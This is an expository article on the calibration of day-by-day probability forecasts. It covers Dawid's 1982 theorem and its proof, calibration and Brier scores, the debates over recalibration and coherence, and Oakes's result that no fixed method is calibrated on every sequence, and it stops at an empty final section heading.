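# Calibration of day-by-day probability forecasts: from Dawid's requirement to calibration on many sets of days at once

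## What does it mean for a sequence of probability forecasts to be calibrated?

Calibration is a property of many probability forecasts taken together. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days. The forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on about thirty of those days, and calibrated overall if the same match holds at every percentage the forecaster uses. A single day cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because a 30% forecast is consistent with both rain and no rain. Meteorologists have long checked their forecasts in this way, and psychologists apply the same check to people's confidence in their own answers. Since the 1980s, statisticians, game theorists and philosophers have studied what it takes to pass the check and how much passing it reveals about the forecaster.

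Before each day t, the forecaster gives a probability p(t) that it will rain. The outcome a(t) is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster sees a(t) before choosing p(t+1), and can use the whole record of past weather and forecasts. This is called online, or sequential, forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid contrasted it with submitting forecasts for every day of the coming year on 31 December. The daily feedback matters because a forecaster whose probabilities have been too high can notice the error. Rain is the customary example, but any event that either happens or doesn't happen each day would do.

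To check such a record, Dawid takes all the days on which the forecast was close to some value, say 30%, and finds the proportion on which it rained. He repeats this for every value and plots the proportions against the forecasts to get the calibration curve. A well-calibrated forecaster's curve runs along the diagonal.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, printed the figures for such a curve from 85 rain forecasts. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his five groups came out like this:

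| Forecast chance of rain | Proportion of those occasions with rain |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

Rain became more common as the forecasts rose, so the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones. But from the second row down the forecasts were too high, which puts the curve below the diagonal. When he forecast rain as nearly certain, it rained half the time. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

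### Two measures of the error

Calibration curves are awkward to compare, so researchers summarize each one as a single number, usually in one of two ways.

Take a forecast value p. Let n(p) be the number of days on which the forecaster announced p, and r(p) the number of those days on which it rained. The forecaster in effect predicted n(p) × p rainy days in that group, so the gap between fact and forecast is r(p) − n(p)p. The calibration error is the sum of these gaps over all the values used, each taken without its sign:

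total error = Σ |r(p) − n(p)p|.

Suppose the forecaster says 0.3 on ten days, and it rains on 4 of them. On ten other days the forecast is 0.8, and it rains on 7. The forecasts imply 3 rainy days in the first group and 8 in the second, so the first had one too many and the second one too few. Adding the errors without their signs gives 2 over twenty days, or 0.1 a day. With their signs, the errors would cancel. The forecaster predicted 3 + 8 = 11 rainy days in total and 11 occurred, so a check on the grand total would find no error.

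The other measure squares the distance between the forecast and the frequency of rain, and weights each group by its share of the T days:

squared score = Σ (n(p)/T) × (r(p)/n(p) − p)².

In the example, the frequencies are 0.4 against a forecast of 0.3, and 0.7 against 0.8. Each is off by 0.1, so each squared error is 0.01, and so is their weighted average. A reader who sees 0.01 without knowing which measure it is could easily think this forecaster is excellent. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, notes that the two measures are nevertheless equivalent for most purposes, because the squared score always lies between K² and K, where K is the absolute error per day. If either measure approaches zero, the other does too.

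The squared version is attractive because it is one part of the Brier score, which is now usually defined as the average over all days of (p(t) − a(t))², with lower scores being better. (Brier's original summed over rain and no-rain separately and so came out twice as large.) For the twenty days the Brier score is 0.235. Foster and Hart (2022) explain in *Calibeating* that it is exactly the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the days within each group are. In the 0.3 group the rain frequency was 0.4, so the best single forecast for that group, 0.4, would have left an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For the 0.8 group the same calculation gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of the two, 0.225, is the refinement score, and adding the calibration score of 0.01 gives 0.235. The Brier score is one of the scoring rules, formulas that grade a forecaster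 on the forecast and the outcome, which are a rival way of judging forecasts.

### Why forecasts need rounding

Everything so far depends on the forecaster using the same number more than once. Suppose instead that the forecasts are 0.3012, 0.2987, 0.3105 and so on, never repeating. The long-run requirement, that it should rain on a fraction p of the days with forecast p, then has nothing to apply to, because each forecast is used on only one day. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, call the intuitive definition meaningless in this case. The error formulas still give a result, but the errors are too large. Each day becomes its own group with a rain frequency of 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0.3012 on a rainy day counts as an error of almost 0.7, and even a forecaster who knew the exact chances would appear badly calibrated.

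The remedy is to group nearby forecasts. One can group them afterwards, as Brier did, or require the forecaster to choose from a short list of probabilities. Foster and Vohra do the latter and consider this a minor restriction, since many weather forecasters already give probabilities to only one decimal place. Dawid used a tolerance, counting together all days whose forecasts fall within some small distance of a chosen value.

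Hart uses N evenly spaced values, placed so that no probability is more than 1/(2N) from one of them. With N = 10 the values are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and rounding adds at most 0.05 to the average daily error. A finer list reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer days for each value. If the chance of rain is spread evenly over the whole range, each value gets about T/N days, and the frequency of rain on those days differs by chance from the true probability by roughly one over the square root of the number of days. Keeping that difference down to 1/N takes about N² days per value, or N³ in total. That is about a thousand days for ten values and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for a hundred.

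Grouping forecasts can also make a forecaster look better or worse calibrated than they are. In the 85 forecasts above, someone who always said 61% and someone who always said 79% would be in the same row. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the experimental literature, describes a partial remedy that psychologists used, which was to plot each group's frequency against its average forecast instead of the label on the range. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel within a group.

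### A calibrated forecast can be useless

Suppose dry and rainy days always alternate, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters on this sequence. The first says 0.5 every day. The second sees the pattern and says 0, 1, 0, 1. The third also sees it but hedges slightly, saying 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9. After any even number of days T, the measures are as follows.

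| Forecast | Total calibration error | Squared calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | 0.1 × T | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, although the second knows tomorrow's weather and the first is no help in choosing a day for a picnic. Only the third is miscalibrated, with an error that grows by a tenth every day, yet its forecasts would help with that choice.

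Foster and Hart explain the discrepancy by separating two functions of a forecast. It sorts the days into bins, one for each number announced, and labels each bin with that number. Calibration concerns only the labels. The timid forecaster sorts the days perfectly but mislabels both bins, which anyone can correct afterwards by reading 0.1 as 0 and 0.9 as 1. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has one correctly labelled bin, and no relabelling can make it more informative because it mixes wet and dry days.

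The meteorologist Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are unless we also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain. These forecasts can be calibrated, but making them requires only past records and no knowledge of the current weather.

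Calibration is therefore at best a minimum requirement, but it is still a useful one. A forecaster who said 0.7 every day on the alternating sequence would be making a plain mistake, which can fairly be called poor calibration. We can also strengthen the requirement by checking whether the forecasts match the outcomes on chosen sets of days separately. The constant forecast of 0.5 fails this check on the odd days, because the outcome is the same on all of them.

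### Where the criterion came from

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction carry a number showing the forecaster's confidence in it. Lichtenstein and colleagues report his results from 1,951 predictions. Those he marked "almost certain to be verified" came true 98.5% of the time, those of normal probability 93.8%, and the doubtful ones 78.7%. His marks were grades rather than probabilities, so they could not be compared numerically with these percentages, but he was already sorting predictions by confidence and counting successes.

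Early trials of probability forecasts gave mixed results. In 1951 eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City assigned probabilities to 1,095 rain forecasts, choosing from six values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. Their probabilities were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect a natural kind of hedging, since the public more readily forgives a forecast of rain that doesn't come than rain that wasn't forecast. By 1965 the US weather service was including rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide. Its records from April 1967 to March 1968 show excellent calibration for the period immediately after each forecast, with an average error of 0.03, and somewhat worse calibration, with an average error of 0.05, for the most distant of the three periods each forecast covered. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist who did much of the work on verification, credited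 the improvement to years of practice with probabilities and to the forecasts being made on the job rather than in an experiment.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also concluded from American operational and experimental programmes that forecasters could give such probabilities reliably. Dawid inferred from their work that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. Weather forecasters were unusual in this. In most of the other tasks that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

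A different line of thought began with John Pratt's unpublished 1962 seminar paper at the Harvard Business School, *Must Subjective Probabilities be Realized as Relative Frequencies?* In Dawid's account of the argument, a forecaster states each day the median of his distribution for tomorrow's highest temperature, the value he thinks it is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Because he has seen all the earlier results, he gives probability one half to the next temperature exceeding its median, whatever has happened so far. He must therefore believe that the successive results behave like tosses of a fair coin, and that it is next to impossible for 80% of a long run of temperatures to exceed their medians. Dawid's 1982 theorem extended this reasoning from medians to probability forecasts in general.

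### Against what weather, and by when?

Pratt judges the forecaster by the forecaster's own probabilities, which leaves open what happens if the weather does not follow them. Later work therefore treats forecasting as a game against Nature, the name for whatever produces the outcomes. Nature need not follow any probability law. In the most demanding version, it remembers all past weather and forecasts and may choose rain or sunshine solely to spoil the forecaster's record. This assumption is unrealistic, but a guarantee that holds under it holds for every possible sequence of weather.

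Against such an opponent the forecaster may randomise, for example by announcing 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chances. Nature may know those odds when it decides on the weather, but it does not learn which number was drawn until the outcome is fixed. The draw has nothing to do with the chance of rain and only determines which number the forecaster announces. The calibration error uses that number, not the average of the two. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) states that Nature can prevent the forecaster from being calibrated if the forecaster may not randomise.

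Guarantees in this field come in two strengths. Under a limit statement, the error per day tends to zero as the number of days grows, or equivalently, the total error grows more slowly than the number of days. This doesn't restrict the error over any finite stretch of time. Suppose a forecaster says 50% every day for ten years, it never rains, and from then on the forecasts are perfect. The total error reaches 1,825 and stays there. The error per day is still 0.05 after a century, but it tends to zero, so the forecaster counts as calibrated in the limit. Likewise, a perfect first decade doesn't guarantee calibration in the limit. As the statistician Joseph Kadane wrote in his published comment on Dawid's paper, "no finite initial sequence constrains a limit in any way."

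A bound on the error after T days is firmer, because it holds after a definite number of days. Hart proves one for the game against Nature. For any period of at least N³ days, fixed in advance, some randomised forecasting method keeps the expected error per day to at most 1/N, whatever Nature does. The bound is 0.1 for a thousand days and 0.01 for a million. The expected error is an average over the draws, so an unlucky run of draws can still produce a larger error.

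## What did Dawid prove in 1982, and why did it trouble him?

Dawid considered a forecaster who has probabilities for everything that may happen and forecasts from them day by day. He proved that, by those same probabilities, the forecaster must be certain that he will turn out calibrated on almost any set of days anyone might choose to check. The theorem concerns only what the forecaster must believe about his own record, so it involves no adversary and assumes nothing about how the weather behaves. The proof takes less than a page, but the result left Dawid doubting the theory of rational belief from which he had started.

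Dawid's question came out of medicine. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he recalls that statisticians from University College London used to meet twice a year with senior doctors at the Royal College of Physicians to discuss how best to use a limited number of diagnostic tests. When they discussed probabilistic predictions, he began to wonder when such numbers have any bearing on what one wants to know. His 1982 paper used weather forecasting as its example.

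### The coherent forecaster

The forecaster in Dawid's theorem is coherent, in the sense defined by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the bets that person regards as fair. My probability of rain is 0.6 if I regard 60 pence as a fair price, whether I am buying or selling, for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. My probabilities are coherent if no combination of bets that I regard as fair is certain to lose me money. Suppose I give 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. I would then pay £1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, so I would lose 20 pence whether or not it rained. To rule out such losses, my probabilities must obey the ordinary laws of probability.

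A coherent daily forecaster derives all his forecasts from a single probability distribution, which Dawid calls Π, over everything he might ever observe. On the evening before day t, he conditions Π on all he has learned so far, and the resulting probability of rain is his forecast p(t). Π can be any probability distribution. Under it, the days may be independent of one another, or the chance of rain may depend on seasons, cold fronts and reports from other towns.

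### The theorem

To check this forecaster, we select a test set of days using a rule that decides each evening whether to include the next day. The rule may use anything known by then, including past weather, past forecasts and the forecast just made for the next day. Dawid calls such a selection admissible. We then compare the average forecast on the days selected so far with the proportion of those days on which it rained. Dawid proved the following.

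*For any admissible selection, Π gives probability one to this: if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days on them tends to zero.*

The theorem thus already covers sets of days, and ordinary calibration is the special case in which the checker selects the days when the forecast was within some small distance of 0.3. The average forecast on those days is close to 0.3, so the forecaster must be sure that the proportion of rainy days will end up close to 0.3 too. If the permitted distance shrinks towards zero over time, the proportion tends to exactly 0.3. The checker could also select Sundays, days after rain, or days when the forecast was 0.3 and the barometer was falling.

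The event may also change from day to day, as long as it is defined by the time the forecast is made. For example, a forecaster can name a range each day that he gives a 75% chance of containing the next day's highest temperature. He must then be certain that, in the long run, 75% of his ranges will contain it. This extends Pratt's argument about medians.

A checking rule may not use the outcome of the day it is deciding whether to select. If a rule selected only dry days, even a forecaster who knew the exact chances of rain would fail, because none of the selected days would have rain, whatever the forecasts had been. A checker who later drops from the record the days on which the forecaster "was unlucky" makes a milder version of the same mistake.

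### The proof

Fix an admissible rule and number the selected days 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let the miss m(k) be the outcome on the k-th selected day (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. We have to show that the average miss tends to zero.

Under Π, the expected miss is zero on every selected day, given everything known the evening before. If the forecast is 0.3, for example, the miss is 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, which average to zero. Because an admissible rule selects each day before its outcome is known, the selection cannot change this expected value. The running total of misses is therefore like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. Such a total is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is its present value.

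The plain total of the misses doesn't settle down. With a forecast of 0.5 every day, it is typically about 50 away from zero after 10,000 days. Dawid therefore gives the misses shrinking weights and studies

U(n) = m(1) + m(2)/2 + m(3)/3 + … + m(n)/n.

This is still a martingale, because the weight for each day is known the evening before. Now consider the expected value of U(n)². Multiplying out the square produces products of misses on different days, and these have expectation zero, since the later miss has expectation zero whatever the earlier one was. Only the squared misses remain. The expected square of a miss with forecast p is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. So the expected value of U(n)² is at most

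¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = ¼ × π²/6 ≈ 0.41,

where π is the usual 3.14159…. The bound holds for every n, however long the forecasting goes on.

By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale whose expected square stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite number with probability one. So Π assigns probability one to U(n) converging.

What remains is arithmetic, known as Kronecker's lemma. Each miss can be recovered from the weighted total, because m(k) = k × (U(k) − U(k−1)), with U(0) = 0. Adding these up and dividing by n gives

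average miss after n selected days = U(n) − average of U(0), U(1), …, U(n−1).

If U(n) approaches a limit, the average of its past values approaches the same limit, so the difference between the two goes to zero, which proves the theorem.

The proof does not require the days to be independent or similar to each other. With slightly different weights, Dawid also showed how fast the average miss shrinks. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, it shrinks faster than 1/n raised to any power below one half, so the error after n selected days is roughly of the order of 1/√n. The proof also works for forecasts of quantities such as temperature, provided their variance stays bounded.

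The result also holds for several checking rules at once. If Π gives probability one to passing each of two tests, it gives probability one to passing both, and the same is true for any countable list of tests. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, built on this by allowing every rule a computer could carry out.

### Rain that follows rain

The theorem describes what the forecaster expects. Dawid's main example shows that the weather can differ from those expectations even when the forecaster's ordinary calibration curve is perfect.

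The forecaster believes that the days are independent and that each has the same chance of rain. He doesn't know that chance and at first considers all values from 0 to 1 equally plausible. If it has rained on r of the first n days, his forecast for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2). For example, after three rainy days out of eight, he forecasts 0.4.

Suppose now that the weather is persistent, so that rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.8 and a dry day with probability 0.2. These figures are illustrative, as Dawid didn't give any. Half of all days are rainy in the long run, so the forecasts settle near 0.5. Once the forecasts have settled, a typical stretch of 1,000 days looks like this.

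| Days checked | Number of days | Rainy days forecast | Rainy days observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| After a rainy day | 500 | 250 | 400 |
| After a dry day | 500 | 250 | 100 |

Overall the forecaster is calibrated at 0.5, the only value he ends up using. On the days after rain, his forecasts average 0.5, but it rains 80% of the time. "The day after rain" is an admissible selection, so the theorem implies he was certain this wouldn't happen.

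Ordinary calibration is a weak test of his beliefs here. As long as the proportion of rainy days settles down, he is bound to pass it in the long run, like a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain. Dawid notes that the proportion fails to settle down only in pathological cases.

A forecaster whose model allowed from the start that tomorrow's weather might depend on today's would learn the two probabilities from the record. He would end up forecasting 0.8 after rain and 0.2 after a dry day, and pass both checks. His average Brier score would be 0.16, against 0.25 for the constant forecast of 0.5. Dawid shows more generally that if some true distribution generates the weather and the forecaster's model includes it, then under mild conditions he will be calibrated in fact, and not only in his own opinion. But the forecaster cannot be sure that his model includes the true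 distribution.

### Thinking it possible that you may be mistaken

Dawid found it hard to accept that a coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated. Although he thought well of experienced weather forecasters, he wrote that probability forecasts are rarely well calibrated in practice, as far as one can judge from a finite record, and that no realistic forecaster would have much faith in his own calibration.

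Some Bayesians regard zero probabilities as a fault in themselves. Dennis Lindley, the leading British Bayesian of the time and Dawid's former head of department, suggested in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* that they are "in a sense, unreasonable". He used the name Cromwell's rule for the principle that nothing possible should have probability zero, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 pleaded with the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule has a practical purpose, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero, so someone who starts out certain that something is false can never learn otherwise.

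Suppose the forecaster in the persistent-weather example had believed almost entirely in independent days, but had given a one-in-a-billion chance to weather that persists with probability 0.8. Each day of such weather would multiply the odds in favour of persistence by about 1.2 on average. After about four months, he would have thought persistence as likely as independence, and soon afterwards it would have dominated his forecasts. He would have corrected himself while remaining coherent.

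This remedy is limited because, however many possibilities the forecaster adds, he still has a single distribution Π, to which the theorem applies. He therefore remains certain that he has added enough. After adding the new possibility, for example, he is certain of passing the check on days after rain, and also on days after two rainy days or after a rainy Sunday.

Dawid recognised that Cromwell's rule needs exceptions, because an idealised dart must land at some exact point on the board and each point has probability zero. He therefore proposed a version in which a person may give probability zero only to events that can reasonably be ignored, such as the dart hitting a point specified in advance. Being a badly calibrated forecaster is clearly not such an event. De Finetti's coherence forbids only bets that are certain to lose, so it lets forecasters give probability zero to being badly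 calibrated, but Dawid's version of Cromwell's rule does not. Since he found the rule compelling, he concluded that "my confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken."

### Why a coherent forecaster may not correct himself

Dawid argued that recalibration, a seemingly obvious remedy for a bad record, is incoherent for a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Recalibrating means adjusting new forecasts to match the past record. If it rained on two hundred of the thousand days when the forecaster said 30%, he would say 20% the next time he felt like saying 30%.

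Without that feedback, a coherent forecaster can be sure that she will be miscalibrated. Suppose she assigns 70% to each of a thousand statements about an unfamiliar subject and learns the answers only at the end. She thinks she is equally likely to be good at this subject, in which case 90% of the statements are true, or bad at it, in which case 50% are. Her 70% for each statement is coherent, yet she is sure that the final proportion will be close to 90% or 50%. If someone tells her the first fifty answers, she will coherently change her probability for the rest.

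Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) showed more generally that, without feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events if and only if she regards them as independent. The woman in the example doesn't, since learning that one statement is true would make her more confident in the others. J. M. Harrison had claimed in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) that people unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent.

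Kadane and Lichtenstein agree with Dawid that a coherent person who gets feedback always expects to be calibrated. The woman who hears each answer before judging the next statement soon moves from 70% to about 90% or about 50%, and is calibrated either way. Recalibration is then unnecessary. When the weather forecaster says 30% today, his probability already takes into account the two hundred rainy days in a thousand. If he then changes it to 20% because of that record, he gives the same event two different probabilities on the same information. Either 30% was never his real probability, or he is abandoning the distribution it came from.

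Dawid added that recalibration may not achieve much. It can repair the calibration curve but leave the forecasts wrong on other sets of days. In the persistent weather example, the forecaster's record at 0.5 is perfect, so recalibration would leave every forecast unchanged, including those for the days after rain. Deliberately quoting numbers other than one's real probabilities to improve one's record has the same limitation.

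Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, later described another obstacle, which doesn't depend on feedback. They consider a correction that replaces every probability p with a new value f(p), regardless of the event. Suppose exactly one of five possibilities must come true, and each has probability 0.2. If the correction changes 0.2 to 0.3, the new probabilities add up to 1.5. Only 0.2 keeps the total at 1. The same reasoning with n equally likely possibilities shows that f(1/n) must equal 1/n, and adding the probabilities of k of them gives f(k/n) = k/n. So if the probabilities are coherent both before and after the correction, the correction changes nothing.

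This result allows corrections that depend on the event. Someone who knows that a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain can read his 80% for rain as 70% and his 20% for no rain as 30%, provided she doesn't correct every 80% in the same way. The result also assumes that the forecaster's numbers were coherent probabilities. Kadane and Fischhoff point out that in laboratory studies they often may not be, since people's answers shift with the response scale and the difficulty of the questions. They would rather improve people's judgments through prompt, unambiguous feedback than correct them afterwards.

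### Dawid's remedy

Dawid compared the forecaster with a statistical system for medical diagnosis. Doctors use such a system as long as it seems to be working, and modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with patients' outcomes. Nobody finds this puzzling, because nobody thought the system infallible. He concluded that a forecaster should treat his own distribution Π just as tentatively. If an event that he can't ignore happens despite having probability zero under Π, he should suspect Π and then adjust or replace it.

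No one observes an infinite sequence, so Dawid proposed a finite version. A person testing Π chooses in advance an event to which Π gives a probability close to zero, such as poor calibration over a long record, and doubts Π if that event occurs. This is close to the classical significance tests that many Bayesians reject. Choosing the event in advance is essential because every particular sequence of a thousand wet and dry days is extremely improbable, and one of them has to occur.

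Dawid saw two weaknesses in this proposal. Revising Π this way is incoherent, because Π already determined how the forecaster would respond to every possible record. And a forecaster who revises is not guaranteed to do better, even in calibration, than one who stays coherent.

He still kept to the idea. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) combined de Finetti's personal probabilities with the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that scientific theories be refutable. An observer refutes a probabilistic theory when an event chosen in advance, to which the theory gives probability one, fails to happen. When Vovk and Shafer raised the objection that probability one seems impractical, Dawid agreed that it was "completely unachievable" and said he had used it because it came with a nice theory. He also called himself a very untypical Bayesian for wanting to test his own models.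 As far as he remembered, Lindley had never taken an interest in that.

### Kadane's reply

In his comment on the paper, Kadane did not dispute the theorem and found its conclusion reasonable. He read it as expressing the belief that in the infinitely far future the forecaster will have learned all there is to learn about tomorrow's rain, "down to an irreducible stochastic nub".

Kadane's first point was that coherence is a very mild requirement. A coherent person's beliefs must fit together, but they need not fit the world. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though Kadane would expect him to be proved wrong within a few days. So we shouldn't be surprised that a coherent person can be certain of something false. Kadane is right, but his point doesn't fully answer Dawid. The person in this example could have chosen a less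 reckless distribution, whereas every distribution, even the most cautious, makes its holder certain of being calibrated.

Kadane's second objection was that no finite record settles a limit, which leaves it unclear when Dawid's forecaster should start to worry. A martingale inequality due to Hoeffding and Azuma partly answers this, because it also applies to finite records. In the example of the persistent weather, any coherent forecaster must give a probability of less than one in 10²⁶ to a gap of 0.25 or more between average forecast and rain frequency on the first 500 days after rain. Such a gap doesn't contradict the forecaster's distribution Π, but it comes about as close to a contradiction as a finite record can. How small the probability should be before he gives up Π remains a matter of judgment, and Dawid admitted that he could see no clear logical principles for deciding it.

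The third objection concerns Π itself. To state the whole distribution, a forecaster would have to list everything he might ever learn that bears on the weather, including reports from other places and meteorological theories nobody has yet thought of. He would have to say when he might learn each thing and how much it would influence him, and he could never forget anything. Kadane regarded this as beyond human ability. A forecaster who had done it would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, so he would have no reason to change his mind when one came along.

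This seems to me the strongest of the three objections, though it supports Dawid's practical advice as much as it weakens his argument. Real forecasters never have a complete Π. They work with a rough version, such as one that assumes the days are independent, and when their forecasts fit the record badly, they notice a possibility they had left out. Adding it doesn't break any commitment they had made. Kadane can therefore keep coherence as an ideal, and Dawid can say that actual forecasters must treat their distributions as provisional.

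Other subjectivists went further and rejected the test. Frank Lad's *The calibration question* (1984) argues that a limiting frequency is irrelevant to evaluating any event's probability. It proposes a definition of calibration that applies to a person's whole body of opinion, under which every coherent opinion is well calibrated. This removes the conflict, but calibration can then no longer be used to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones among coherent people. Draper's *Coherence and calibration* (2006) takes the opposite view, that all Bayesian work needs both as guides.

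### How rare is success?

Three decades later, the philosopher Gordon Belot returned to Dawid's worry in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013). He shows that, for any given forecasting method, the infinite weather sequences on which it is calibrated are rare in a topological sense, even if the check only separates forecasts of at least one half from those below. Suppose two players take turns extending the weather record, each adding as many days as they like. One of them can always make the method fail, whatever the other does. Yet Bayesian forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated, even though the sequences on which they would be are rare in this sense.

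But sequences in which the proportion of rainy days settles down are also rare in this topological sense, since a player can keep adding long wet spells and long dry ones. Few people would conclude that they should expect the climate to have no long-run average. Belot's result similarly gives little reason to think that a particular forecaster will fail. It does make it harder to argue that rationality requires forecasters to be certain of success. Belot notes that this is no special problem for pragmatic statisticians, who do not claim that rationality requires coherence.

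Dawid ended his paper by considering whether some coherent distribution could adjust to its own record so well that it would stay calibrated whatever the weather, which would remove the conflict. He thought this doubtful, although not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that there is no such distribution.

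## Can any fixed forecasting method be calibrated whatever happens?

Oakes settled the question Dawid had left open. His argument covers every fixed method, meaning any rule that turns the record so far into one definite forecast for tomorrow. A coherent forecaster who sees only the weather follows such a rule, and so does someone who recalibrates by a set recipe. Conversely, any such rule defines a probability distribution over all weather sequences, because multiplying its daily probabilities gives the probability of any run of days. Finding a self-calibrating distribution is therefore the same as finding a fixed method that is calibrated on every sequence.

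### Weather that depends on the forecast

Oakes lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast. When the forecast is x, it rains with probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above 1/2.

After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, after 50% rain is certain, and after 70% the chance is 30%. The chance of rain never equals the forecast x, because it is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, which is larger than x, and 1 − x when x is above 1/2, which is smaller than x.

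Suppose the forecaster says 30% on infinitely many days. Each of those days has an independent 80% chance of rain, so the frequency of rain on them tends to 80% with probability one. Every other forecast he uses infinitely often fails in the same way. Dawid had asked for calibration on every possible sequence, so one law of weather under which the forecaster fails is enough to show that he doesn't meet that requirement. This is consistent with Dawid's theorem, because such a failure has probability zero under the forecaster's own distribution Π, even though it has probability one under the law that generates the weather. Dawid's doubts in 1982 rested on the wide variety of sets of days that a checker might choose, but Oakes needed only the ordinary check on days with the same forecast.

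His argument requires forecasts to repeat. Suppose they fall towards 50% without reaching it: 60%, 55%, 52.5% and so on. The chances of rain are then 40%, 45%, 47.5% and so on. Both the forecasts and the chances approach 50%, so the frequency of rain does too, and the forecaster ends up calibrated.

### Rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%

A simpler rule closes this gap without using chance. It rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, credit the rule to Dawid, whose comment on Oakes's article was published as *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference* (1985). V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, and other writers attribute the resulting sequence to Oakes, although Oakes's own example was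 random.

The forecaster from Dawid's 1982 example, who says (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n, fares like this:

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 = 50% | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 ≈ 33% | rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 2/4 = 50% | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 = 40% | rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 3/6 = 50% | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 ≈ 43% | rain |

The pattern continues forever. After 1,000 days, the forecaster has said exactly 50% on 500 days, and it rained on none of them. On the other 500 days his forecasts were slightly below 50% and added up to about 248 expected rainy days, but it rained on all 500. His total looks excellent, with about 498 rainy days forecast and 500 observed.

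He might notice the alternation and say 0% for the next day that ought to be dry, but 0% is below 50%, so it rains. Noticing patterns doesn't help him, because Nature's rule depends only on the forecast his method finally produces. Anyone who knows a fixed method can work out its forecasts in advance and write down the whole bad sequence before the first day.

Such a sequence is bad only for the method it was built against. The alternating weather above is easy for a forecaster who says 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%. Every sequence has some method that predicts it perfectly, but no single method does well on all of them. This limit also applies to any rule for learning from experience, since such a rule is a fixed method, and Dawid's title refers to this wider point.

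### High-low calibration

Belot uses the term high-low calibration for a check on just two sets of days, those with forecasts of at least 50% and those with forecasts below 50%. To pass, a method only needs the gap between its average forecast and the frequency of rain to shrink to zero on each set that is infinite. Every fixed method fails this check against Nature's rule, because at least one of the two sets must be infinite, and on that set the average forecast is always at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain.

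If the checker merges the two sets and looks only at all days together, a fixed method can pass whatever the weather. In one described by Vovk and colleagues, the forecaster compares the number of rainy days so far with the number of days he has forecast rain. He says 100% if the first total is higher, 0% if it is lower, and either if they are equal, so the totals never differ by more than one. If he starts with 0% against Nature's rule, his forecasts are 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%, and the weather is rain, dry, rain, dry. He passes the check even though every forecast is as wrong as possible.

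Nature's rule needs a sharp line at 50% and advance knowledge of which side the forecast will fall on. A forecaster who picks at random between, say, 49% and 51% denies Nature that knowledge, although V'yugin proves that the error then cannot shrink to zero unless the gaps between the possible forecasts do. If the checker's sets have soft edges, a forecaster can let the forecasts drift towards 50%, where the check can no longer separate high days from low ones.

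### Weather that defeats every program

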